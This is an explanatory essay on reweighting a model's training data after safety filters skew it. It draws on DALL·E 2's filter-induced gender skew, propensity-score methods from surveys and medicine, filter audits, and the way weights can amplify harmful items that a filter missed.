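# Reweighting training data after safety filtering: what propensity score practice teaches

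## How a safety filter skewed DALL·E 2's data, and how weights were used to correct it

A safety filter is a rule or classifier that removes items developers judge harmful, such as pictures of graphic violence, from a model's training data so that the model doesn't learn to produce them. Filters also remove some harmless items, and they rarely do so evenly. A filter may remove harmless pictures of one subject far more often than harmless pictures of another, and a model trained on the remaining data will tend to reproduce that skew. Reweighting can correct the skew without restoring the removed items. The developer multiplies each remaining item's training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by a number called a weight, so that the kinds of item the filter made scarce count for more.

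Statisticians have corrected surveys with weights of this kind since the 1950s, and medical researchers use them to compare treated and untreated patients who already differed before treatment began. The medical version uses the propensity score, introduced in 1983, which is the probability that a person with given measured characteristics receives a treatment. In 2022 OpenAI built weights in nearly the same way for DALL·E 2, its system for generating images from written prompts, after finding that its safety filters had made women less common in the data. Developers can therefore learn from four decades of experience with propensity scores what to expect from the method and how it fails.

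### The filters and what they removed

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In a 2022 post about preparing that data, the company said it wanted to remove images with graphic violence or sexual content. For each category, it wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. It then enlarged the labelled set by active learning, which uses the current classifier to help choose the images that people label next.

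For part of this labelling, OpenAI set the classifier to flag nearly everything that might be harmful, and people labelled the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images that the classifier was missing, the engineers trained hundreds of versions of it on different splits of the labelled data, noted which harmful images those versions tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for images that closely resembled them.

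For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a cautious threshold that favoured recall (the share of harmful images that the filter catches) over precision (the share of caught images that are harmful). OpenAI reasoned that a developer can teach a model more later by fine-tuning it on extra data, but that making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were false positives that did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

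To test the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but its output also differed on prompts for other kinds of images. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated almost exclusively men. For "military protest", the filtered model almost never generated guns, according to a figure caption from the post quoted in Bouchard's *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*.

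OpenAI offered two hypotheses for why filtering removed a disproportionate share of the images of women. Even if the original data held about as many women as men, it might show women more often in sexualized contexts, so a filter for sexual content would remove more images of them. The classifiers might also be biased because of how OpenAI defined the categories or built the models. Comparing the two GLIDE models does not show which explanation is right, but this hardly matters for reweighting, since both leave the same gap in the data. A press report in the AI Incident Database described the dilemma that resulted. The researchers filtered sexual content because it could disproportionately harm women, but the filtering harmed women in another way, which the report called erasure.

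A handful of prompts is weak evidence, so OpenAI looked for a measure that covered the whole dataset. The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, and counting words in captions takes little compute. The company compared how often some hand-picked keywords, such as "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

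### Cats, dogs and the idea of a weight

OpenAI explained its remedy with a toy dataset in which half the photos show cats and half show dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving 250 cat photos and 125 dog photos out of an original 1,000. A generative model that matches the filtered data would draw cats twice as often as dogs. OpenAI's fix was to multiply the loss of every dog photo by 2, which has the same effect as showing the model each dog photo twice.

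Scaling the weights so that they average 1 is convenient. The filter kept 375 of 1,000 photos, an overall keep rate of 0.375. Dividing that by the keep rate for each animal gives a weight of 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75 for a cat photo and 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5 for a dog photo. The 250 cat photos then count as 187.5, as do the 125 dog photos, so each animal again makes up half of the total, which is still 375. A dog photo still counts twice as much as a cat photo, as in OpenAI's version, because multiplying all the weights by a constant rescales the loss without changing any photo's share of it.

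The remaining dog photos stand in for the removed ones. The method doesn't restore any removed photos, which makes it attractive after a safety filter. It also means that the result is limited by how well the remaining photos represent the removed ones.

### From a toy to a real dataset

The toy example depends on the photos already being sorted into cats and dogs. With real images, nobody knows in advance which categories the filter has affected, and OpenAI wanted a method that didn't require choosing them by hand. It needed the density ratio, which is how many times more common a given kind of image is in the unfiltered data than in the filtered data. For dogs in the toy example, this ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 1.5, which is the same as their weight.

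A classifier can estimate this ratio without anyone naming a category. OpenAI took the approach from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), in which Choi, Grover and colleagues had a large biased dataset and a small reference dataset that they trusted more. They trained a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from, and turned its output into weights for the biased images. On CelebA, a collection of face photos, the weights reduced the measured bias in single attributes such as gender by 49.3% at the heavier of two levels of skew and by 23.9% at the lighter, compared with baseline methods.

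Choi and colleagues trained their generative model on both the biased and the reference datasets. OpenAI couldn't do the same because its reference was the unfiltered data, which contained the images it wanted to keep away from its model. It could use the unfiltered data to set the weights, but not to train the generative model.

OpenAI trained the source classifier (the model that predicts which dataset an image came from) on images from both datasets, with a prior probability of 0.5 that an image came from the unfiltered one. In the cats and dogs example, drawing 600 photos from each dataset gives 300 cats and 300 dogs from the unfiltered one, and 400 cats and 200 dogs from the filtered one. Of the 500 dogs, 300 are from the unfiltered dataset, so a good classifier gives a dog a 0.6 probability of coming from that dataset, or odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. For a cat, the odds are 300 / 400 =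 0.75. These odds are the same weights as before, and the classifier can produce them without any information about how the filter works.

OpenAI used the same odds as its general formula:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In OpenAI's example, an image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI used a linear probe on a small CLIP model as the classifier. CLIP is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content, and a linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can use such a list. It multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds the results. OpenAI deliberately chose a simple classifier because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact decisions instead of the broad categories that the filter affected.

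### How well it worked

OpenAI fine-tuned its earlier filtered model with the new weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where it had previously shown bias. OpenAI then repeated the keyword count, weighting each caption by its image's weight. For most of the keywords it checked, filtering now changed the frequency less. "Man" was 1% less frequent than before filtering, and "woman" was 1% more frequent.

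OpenAI was inconsistent about which figure belonged to which word. It first gave the figures before weighting as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". When it reported the figures after weighting, it named "man" first and "woman" second, then listed their previous values as 14% and 6%, "respectively". Most likely, the writer swapped the words but kept the numbers in order, which would mean that "woman" ended at 1% and "man" at –1%. A news article in The Decoder, *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, gives the figures in that order. The inconsistency matters little, because both words ended within about a percentage point of where they had been before filtering.

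The keyword result is stronger evidence because the weights came from images and the check used captions, so the classifier had no direct way to fit the test. But it is evidence only about the weighted data, not the model's output. OpenAI reported only a qualitative improvement in the output, without figures, on examples it already knew to be biased. That comparison concerned a model that had first trained on unweighted filtered data and was then fine-tuned with the weights. OpenAI also called the keyword metric "just a proxy for actual filtering bias".

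OpenAI also set a modest goal for the weights, which was to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women for "a ceo", and perfect weights would have restored that imbalance. OpenAI later used a separate, system-level technique to increase diversity in the released product. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that the technique was applied to prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender, and that users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Impressions of the released product are therefore little evidence of how well the weights worked.

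For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery less selective and used them alongside more specific filters for sub-categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). The change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. When a developer can safely loosen the filter, doing so seems better than weighting, because it recovers real images, while weights only make the images that passed the filter count for more. Weights are useful for the skew that remains after the developer has loosened the filter as far as safety allows.

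### The same weights in surveys and medicine

Survey statisticians faced this problem decades before image generators existed. An agency may interview one in ten city households but one in two rural households, because rural households are few and it needs enough of them in the sample. A plain average of the answers would then give the countryside too much influence. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general solution for samples with unequal selection probabilities. If a household had probability π of entering the sample, its answer gets the weight 1/π. Each sampled city household therefore counts as ten and each rural one as two, and the weighted sum estimates the total for the whole population. This method is called inverse probability weighting.

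The survey agency knows π because it designed the sample. A medical researcher who works from hospital records usually does not know the corresponding probability, since doctors and patients made the choices. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, gave that unknown probability its name and its theory. They wrote z = 1 for a patient who receives the treatment and x for the patient's measured characteristics, or covariates, and defined the propensity score as

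e(x) = P(z = 1 | x)

In a randomized trial the function e is known. In other studies the researcher has to estimate it, for example with a logistic regression that predicts treatment from the covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among patients with the same propensity score, treated and untreated patients have the same distribution of x. A researcher can therefore adjust for this single number instead of a long list of covariates and still remove the bias due to all of them, though not the bias due to anything unmeasured.

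Their paper used the score for matching, for sorting patients into subclasses and for regression adjustment. The score's use as a weight comes from survey sampling. The tutorial *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* traces the motivation for treatment weights to Horvitz and Thompson's estimator.

Suppose that a hospital has 100 older and 100 younger patients waiting for a heart transplant, and that its doctors screen the hearts of 80 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones. A simple average over the 100 screened patients would not show how candidates in general would fare with screening, because four-fifths of those screened are older. The propensity scores are 0.8 for older patients and 0.2 for younger ones. With weights of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5, the 80 older patients count as 100 and the 20 younger ones also count as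 100, which is the mix in the full group.

These weights add up to 200, although the doctors screened only 100 people. Researchers therefore often "stabilise" them. *Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies* explains, in its discussion of cardiac screening, that this means multiplying each treated patient's weight by the overall proportion of patients who received the treatment, which brings the average weight to about 1. Here the proportion is 0.5, so the weights become 0.625 and 2.5. The same calculation gave 0.75 and 1.5 for the cats and dogs.

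### Why the classifier's odds equal r/e

The match between the medical weights and OpenAI's is exact, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p(x) be the distribution of items with features x in the unfiltered data and q(x) their distribution in the filtered data. Let e(x) be the keep probability, the chance that an item with features x survives the filter, and let r be the overall keep rate. An item is in the filtered data if it was in the unfiltered data and survived, so by Bayes' rule

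q(x) = p(x) · e(x) / r

Rearranging gives the density ratio:

p(x) / q(x) = r / e(x)

Now mix equal numbers of items from the two datasets and ask where an item with features x came from. The probability that it came from the unfiltered data is p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and the probability that it came from the filtered data is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators:

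P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p(x) / q(x) = r / e(x)

OpenAI's weight is therefore the stabilised propensity weight, provided the classifier's probabilities are right and e(x) is above zero. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same quotient as the standard correction for a training set distorted by selection. With these weights, the average loss over the filtered data equals the average loss over the unfiltered data.

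Mixing the two datasets equally is convenient but not necessary. If the engineers had pooled them at their natural sizes, the unfiltered side would have been larger by a factor of 1/r, and the odds would have been 1/e(x), Horvitz and Thompson's original weight. Choi and colleagues include a factor in their formula that corrects for any mixing proportions in the classifier's training pool.

For DALL·E 2, r was about 0.95. No keep probability exceeds 1, so no correct weight can fall below r, and the weights could lower an image's influence by 5% at most. Nearly all the correction had to come from raising the weights of the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. OpenAI's keyword figures are probably changes in each word's share of the data. Weights that average 1 leave the total about 5% below the original, so raw counts would still have shown a drop of about that size after a perfect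 correction. On this reading, the filters removed about 18% of the images with "woman" in the caption (1 – 0.95 × 0.86) and about 11% of those with "man". Average weights of 1.16 for the first group and 1.06 for the second would restore their shares. These average corrections are small, though single images may have received far larger weights.

### Where a filter differs from a doctor

In the medical literature's terms, the target distribution is the one that the weighted data should match. For OpenAI, that was the unfiltered data.

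| Term in medicine | In the screening example | After a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Heart screening | Surviving the filter |
| Covariates | The patient's age | The features of an item that the source classifier uses |
| Propensity score | Chance of screening at a given age | Keep probability, e |
| Overlap, or positivity | Patients of every age have some chance of screening | Every kind of item in the target distribution has some chance of surviving |

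Doctors treat similar patients differently, and this variation does not carry over to safety filtering. Of two candidates of the same age with the same test results, one may get the screening and the other may not, because they saw different doctors or because the clinic was full that week. This variation gives a propensity score between 0 and 1 its meaning and allows the screened patient to fairly represent the unscreened one. The method already has trouble when the variation is small. According to *Real world data and data science in medical research*, propensity scores often overlap poorly between treatment groups when the choice of treatment depends strongly on the patient's background.

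A safety filter is the extreme case. It usually scores each image and removes everything above a fixed threshold, so the keep probability for an exact image is either 0 or 1. Every surviving image then has e = 1 and the same weight, r, so the weights don't correct the skew. The keep probability can fall between 0 and 1 only when it describes a group of images, for example if 70% of beach photos survive.

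However, the surviving beach photos are the ones with lower scores, not a random 70%. Kimura and Hino's result assumes that once the features x are fixed, selection does not depend on anything else that matters for the loss, but within such a group it plainly does. Weights can restore the right number of beach photos, but all of them will be the kind the filter lets through.

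## Measuring what the filter removed and choosing the distribution to restore

Weights are worth computing only if the filter changed the mix of the data. A developer who still has the unfiltered data can check this by comparing removal rates across groups of items, where a group's removal rate is the share of its items that the filter removed. If every group has the same rate, the filtered data have the same mix as the unfiltered data and need no correction, but in practice the rates usually differ.

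### Whom and what filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured removal rates for seven filters of the kinds language-model developers use. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In each sample, they matched about 128,000 mentions of people to a database of gender and origin, then counted the mentions each filter removed. The table gives the results for five of the filters. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' label for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

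| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

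The Shutterstock list, mainly sexual words, removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men. The Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of men than of women, but it selects for quality. It kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

The Shutterstock list removed so little that it hardly changed the overall mix. Western women fell from 17.3% of all mentions to 17.0%, so the formula r/e would give them a weight of only about 1.02. But among Western women, the occupation that the safety filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among their five most common occupations in the data. Some kinds of text about women therefore probably lost much more than 4%, while most lost less.

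*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a system is in use. The researchers collected sentences that mention a gender or a region from 102,727 Common Crawl documents. They ran four filters on these sentences: the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and the HateBERT classifier. Of these sentences, 72,659 were flagged by at least one filter. The researchers also ran three guardrails, Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

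Within the flagged set, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions, 48.5% of cisgender mentions and 99.3% of mentions of Central America. The guardrails showed the same pattern. Llama Guard, for instance, flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. The other three filters flagged women and men at almost the same rates, and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. The paper's figures therefore don't fully support its conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often.

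These percentages are shares of the flagged sentences, not removal rates, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter. If the filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about nurses, 8 of them through the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about soldiers, 50 of them through the list, the list would account for 80% of the flagged sentences about nurses and 50% of those about soldiers. Yet it would have removed 0.8% of all the sentences about nurses and 5% of all those about soldiers. To set weights, a developer needs removal rates over all the unfiltered text, as in Stranisci and Hardmeier's table.

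In the 2026 audit, two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the 88.5% is not the filters' false-positive rate. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

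Filters that remove more data can change the mix much more. For an early example, the DataComp project built a dataset of captioned images in 2023 by using CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and keeping the top 30%. This is a quality filter, but the arithmetic is the same for a safety filter. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, reran the filter on 12.8 million pairs. They used Amazon's face-analysis software, which makes errors, to label about 11,000 images that contained a single face. There were 42.1% more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after. Dividing 1.639 by 1.421 shows that the male images were about 15% more likely to be kept, so the female images would need weights about 15% higher to restore the original ratio.

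The filter changed the mix of languages more than the mix of genders. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and the filter kept 48% of them, compared with 30% of all pairs, so English must have made up about 57% of the filtered data. The filter kept captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" less often than captions with other identity words.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how two quality filters change the subject matter of web text. They trained classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens (word pieces) into 24 topics and 24 formats, then compared the mix before and after each filter. FineWeb-Edu, which selects text for its educational value, raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8% and cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations,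 raised entertainment slightly, to 8.8%.

Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's effect came from changing the mix of topics and formats. They trained one model on the text that FineWeb-Edu selected and another on randomly chosen text with the same mix. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on held-out text from the original collection. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on a random sample of that collection, 14.7 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and 12.9 for the model trained on text that matched only the selection's mix. Most of the increase therefore came from which documents the filter chose within each category, and weights based on topic and format could not have undone that part.

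Developers also filter the data for later stages of training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares two filters that each remove 20% of Tulu 3, a collection of examples for training chat models. A language model judge removed 44.3% of the examples from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, 28.2% from WildChat, a set of user conversations, and about 15.5% from each of three mathematics sets. A filter based on gradients, which are used to update a model during training, removed between 7.9% and 19.4% of the same mathematics sets. Two filters that remove the same total can therefore need quite different corrections, so a developer can't rely on removal rates measured for another filter.

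### Whether benchmarks would reveal the change

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that heavy filtering to limit what language models know about biological weapons did little damage to their general abilities. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage. Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. In EleutherAI's blog post about the paper, the researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

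In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of knowledge about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Stricter filter settings mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

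These experiments are good evidence that a filter can remove a lot of text without making a model generally less capable, but weak evidence that the mix of subjects stayed the same, because a broad benchmark averages over many subjects. Suppose a filter removes half the text on a subject that supplies 1% of a benchmark's 10,000 questions, and accuracy on those questions falls by 10 percentage points. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, well below its sampling error of about half a point.

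Benchmark scores can rise while the data move away from the original. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, FineWeb-Edu raised the average score on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%, but perplexity on the original kind of text got worse. Most benchmarks also don't measure what a skewed dataset changes. OpenAI found a skew in DALL·E 2's data by counting "woman" and "man" in the captions, and an exam-style benchmark would not have revealed it.

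O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their filters probably removed many harmless documents, and that this might affect the models "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks". Their more precise filter used a trained classifier to review the documents that contained blocklisted terms, but it still removed an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a question about protecting C# programs from reverse engineering. A model that learned less about such subjects could still score well on every benchmark in the study.

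They did guard against one foreseeable shift, a change in the share of scientific text. In the final training stage, they replaced the documents that the more precise filter removed with others that contained blocklisted terms but had passed the classifier's review. When enough approved documents are available, replacement seems better than weighting, for the same reason that loosening a filter does.

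*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about the mix. It reports that extra data of almost any kind helped language models that were large enough and trained for long enough. It suggests this is because language models are "highly resistant to covariate shifts", which are changes in how common different kinds of text are, rather than errors in the text. If that is right, a model can predict each kind of text well despite a skewed mix. But some outputs, such as how often an image generator draws a woman for "a ceo", depend on the proportions in the data, however accurate the model is otherwise.

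Outsiders can seldom check the mix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data among the material that Beam's developers filtered, but its section on filtering gives no amounts. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most of the recent ones described their filters only in general terms.

### Which distribution to restore

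A gap in removal rates may come from harmful material that the developer wanted to remove or from the filter's mistakes, as in OpenAI's two hypotheses about the missing images of women. The gap alone therefore does not show that the data need correcting. Stranisci and Hardmeier's removal rates and the source classifier's odds combine the two causes.

Whether the weights should close the whole gap depends on the target distribution. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI targeted the whole unfiltered distribution. A developer could instead target the harmless part of the unfiltered data, which a perfect filter would have kept. A third option is the region of overlap, which contains the kinds of items the filter sometimes keeps and sometimes removes.

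Medical researchers make a similar choice when they decide whose outcomes to estimate. A health ministry considering a treatment for everyone needs the average effect on all patients, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/e. A hospital considering withdrawing a treatment needs the effect on the patients who now receive it. Those patients are already the target group, so each gets a weight of 1. Researchers may also care most about patients for whom doctors could reasonably have decided either way. For this group they can use overlap weighting, which gives each treated patient a weight of 1 − e.

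After a safety filter, "all patients" corresponds to the whole unfiltered dataset, "the treated" to the filtered data without reweighting, and patients in doubt to borderline items. Borderline items are a poor target for training a general model because most of the dataset would get almost no weight. An item that the filter would never remove has e = 1 and gets a weight of zero.

Restricting the data to its harmless part is most like applying an eligibility rule in medicine, though the match is inexact. Before computing any weights, medical researchers exclude patients who should never receive the treatment. They can usually determine eligibility from the medical record, but nobody has recorded which of several hundred million images are harmless.

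Targeting only the harmless part of the unfiltered distribution also makes the overlap condition easier to meet. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states, for medical data, that every kind of individual in the target must have some chance of selection. A safety filter is meant to give harmful items no chance, so if it works as intended, targeting the whole unfiltered distribution violates this condition. When the target is the harmless part, only harmless items need some chance of passing the filter.

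### How the usual weights amplify missed harm

The weight 1/e has two parts:

1/e = 1 + (1 – e)/e

A surviving item counts once for itself and (1 – e)/e times for the removed items that resemble it. Researchers want this in a medical study, but some of the items a safety filter removes are harmful, and the survivors then represent those too.

Weighting by 1/e, where e is the probability that the filter keeps a photo, distorts the data even when the filter makes no mistakes. In a set of 1,000 knife photos, 600 might show stabbings and 400 cooking. A perfect filter removes the 600 and keeps the 400, as the developer wanted. But e for knife photos is then 0.4, so each cooking photo gets a weight of 2.5 and the 400 count as 1,000. The model would train as if every stabbing photo had been replaced with a cooking photo.

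Real filters also miss some harmful items. Suppose the filter misses 30 of the 600 harmful photos and wrongly removes 200 of the 400 harmless ones, so 230 photos survive. The source classifier can't distinguish harmful photos of knives from harmless ones, so it gives them all the same weight. To restore the original 1,000, that weight must be 1000/230, or about 4.35. The 30 missed photos then count as 130, and the 200 harmless ones count as 870, more than twice the number of harmless photos that existed before filtering.

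If the developer aims to restore only the harmless mass of 400, the weight is 400/230, or about 1.74. The 30 missed photos then count as 52 and the 200 harmless ones as 348. For the missed photos, 52 is much better than 130 but still more than the 30 they would count as without weights. Any weight above 1 on this group amplifies the harmful photos along with the harmless ones, because the classifier cannot tell them apart.

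Adding 9,000 harmless items of other kinds, all of which survive the filter, brings the dataset to 10,000 items. The table compares the possible targets for this dataset, where h is the chance that an item with given features was harmless before filtering. This chance is 0.4 for the knife photos and 1 for everything else.

| Target | Nearest medical population | Weight on a surviving item | The 30 missed photos count as | Harmful share of the weighted data |
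|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, unchanged | Patients who received the treatment | 1 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Whole unfiltered distribution | All patients | 1/e | 130 | 1.3% |
| Harmless part | All eligible patients | h/e | 52 | 0.6% |
| Region of overlap | Patients for whom doctors might differ | 1 – e | 23 | 13% |

The usual weights are largest where e is smallest, among the surviving items that most resemble the removed ones. Harmful items that the filter missed are likely to be in this group, so they would also get large weights.

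Filters miss some harmful material. In the 2026 audit, no filter had flagged 257,210 of the sentences, but the guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of these as unsafe. The true share is probably lower, because the two students often disagreed with the guardrails. In DataComp, Hong and colleagues found that many images from sexually explicit websites had passed both a filter for such content and the CLIP filter.

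An experiment with image generators gives some idea of what amplifying such material does. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on sets of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe images. In one comparison, they duplicated unsafe images until their share rose from 1.2% to 5%, roughly the effect of giving each one a weight of four. The share of outputs that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 20.6% to 25.5%. It was 16.6% when the training set contained no unsafe images.

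The increase appeared only with adversarial prompts, which made up nine-tenths of the test. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. The duplication also drew equally on nine categories of harm, which weights from a source classifier would not do, so it is an imperfect match for reweighting. Still, Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe images mattered, not their number. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Weights change proportions without adding images, so a developer should not assume that they are harmless just because the filter has already run.

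### The corrected weight and the labels it needs

The weight for the harmless target follows from the same steps as the ordinary one. Let p(x) again be the distribution of features x in the unfiltered data, and let h(x) be the probability that an unfiltered item with those features is harmless. If H is the harmless share of the whole unfiltered dataset, the harmless items have the distribution

t(x) = p(x) · h(x) / H

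Dividing this by the filtered distribution, q(x) = p(x) · e(x) / r, cancels p(x):

t(x) / q(x) = (r / H) · h(x) / e(x)

Since r and H are the same for every item, the weight is proportional to

P(harmless | features) / P(kept | features)

For the knife photos this is 0.4/0.23, or 1.74, as before. The developer can keep the source classifier, whose odds estimate r/e(x), and multiply each weight by an estimate of h(x). If the filter is perfect, e(x) equals h(x) everywhere and all the weights are equal, so the correction doesn't change the distribution of the filtered data.

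This weight matches the surviving data to the harmless data by features alone, so it can't separate harmless photos from harmful ones the filter missed. The knife photos regain the total weight of the original 400 harmless ones, but 13% of that weight falls on the missed harmful photos. A weight of exactly 2 would bring the 200 harmless survivors back to 400, but it would also count the 30 missed photos as 60. Only a better filter, or a person looking through the heavily weighted survivors, can remove those 30.

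The source classifier provides no information about h(x), because it never learns which items are harmful. The filter's decisions don't provide it either. If the developer treats every removed item as harmful and every surviving item as harmless, h(x) equals e(x), all the weights are equal, and the filter's mistakes go undetected. Estimating h(x) therefore requires people to label a random sample of the unfiltered data, including items the filter removed. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) describes the same problem in text datasets whose selection depended on the labels, where the true selection probabilities can't be determined without labels for the unselected examples.

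If a filter removes 5% of the data, a simple random sample of 2,000 items will include only about 100 removed ones. It's more efficient to label 1,000 removed and 1,000 surviving items, then weight each label by the inverse of the item's sampling probability, as Horvitz and Thompson did for surveys. Missed harm will still be hard to measure. If 1% of surviving items are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 harmful ones, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

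The sample should contain real documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on ones written by a language model. A large model instructed to spot weapons content scored best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced the trained model's weapons knowledge and instead raised it slightly. They suspected that real documents differed from the synthetic ones. Labels on synthetic documents could mislead the estimate of h(x) in the same way.

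Computing the weight requires a much less detailed estimate of h(x) than building a better filter does. A few hundred labels can show that about 40% of knife photos are harmless, even if no available classifier can identify which ones. If the estimate can also separate individual harmful items from harmless ones, it is better used to improve the filter.

The extra labelling matters most when the filter removed mainly harmful items. For DALL·E 2, most of the 5% of images that the filters removed were false positives, so the harmful images they caught made up less than 2.5% of the original data. For most kinds of image, h(x) was therefore probably close to 1, which would make the two weights nearly the same. OpenAI's simpler target was reasonable on average, though perhaps not for the kinds of image closest to violence and pornography. A developer can check this for their own filter by labelling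 a few hundred removed items. If nearly all are harmless, the unfiltered distribution is an adequate target. If many are harmful, the usual weights will partly undo the filter, and h(x) is worth estimating.

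## How flexible the classifier should be

Whichever target a developer chooses, the weights start from the source classifier's odds, which depend on how flexible the classifier is. After a safety filter, a perfect source classifier produces useless weights, so the usual engineering aim of making a classifier as confident as the data allow doesn't apply. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept the classifier smoother, or less detailed, than its filters so that it wouldn't learn their exact decisions.

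### A classifier that has learned the filter

Suppose a filter scores each image and removes the 5% that score above a threshold. To train the source classifier, the developer draws 10,000 images from the unfiltered data and 10,000 from the filtered data. About 500 of the unfiltered draws are images the filter removed. The other 9,500 or so, and all 10,000 filtered draws, score below the threshold.

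A classifier that has learned the threshold can identify the 500 removed images with certainty, because they can only have come from the unfiltered data. It can't tell which dataset each of the other 19,500 came from. Since 9,500 came from the unfiltered data and 10,000 from the filtered data, each has odds of 0.95 of being unfiltered. These odds equal r, the weight that r/e(x) gives every survivor when e(x) = 1, so reweighting leaves the mix unchanged. The 500 removed images would get infinite weights, but they are not in the training set.

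The classifier is correct here. Given the full details of an image, r is the density ratio for every surviving image, and more training data would only increase the classifier's confidence in that value. The skew comes entirely from the missing images, and weights can correct it only if the classifier groups some of them with surviving images.

### What a coarser classifier restores

Let f stand for the features that the classifier uses, such as whether a photo shows a beach, and let e(f) be the share of unfiltered items with those features that survive. A well-trained classifier gives every item with features f the weight r/e(f). By the same application of Bayes' rule as before, these items make up p(f) · e(f) / r of the filtered data. Multiplying by the weight gives

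[p(f) · e(f) / r] · [r / e(f)] = p(f)

which is their share of the unfiltered data. The weights therefore restore the distribution of f. But all items with the same f have the same weight, so within each value of f the mix of everything else stays as the filter left it.

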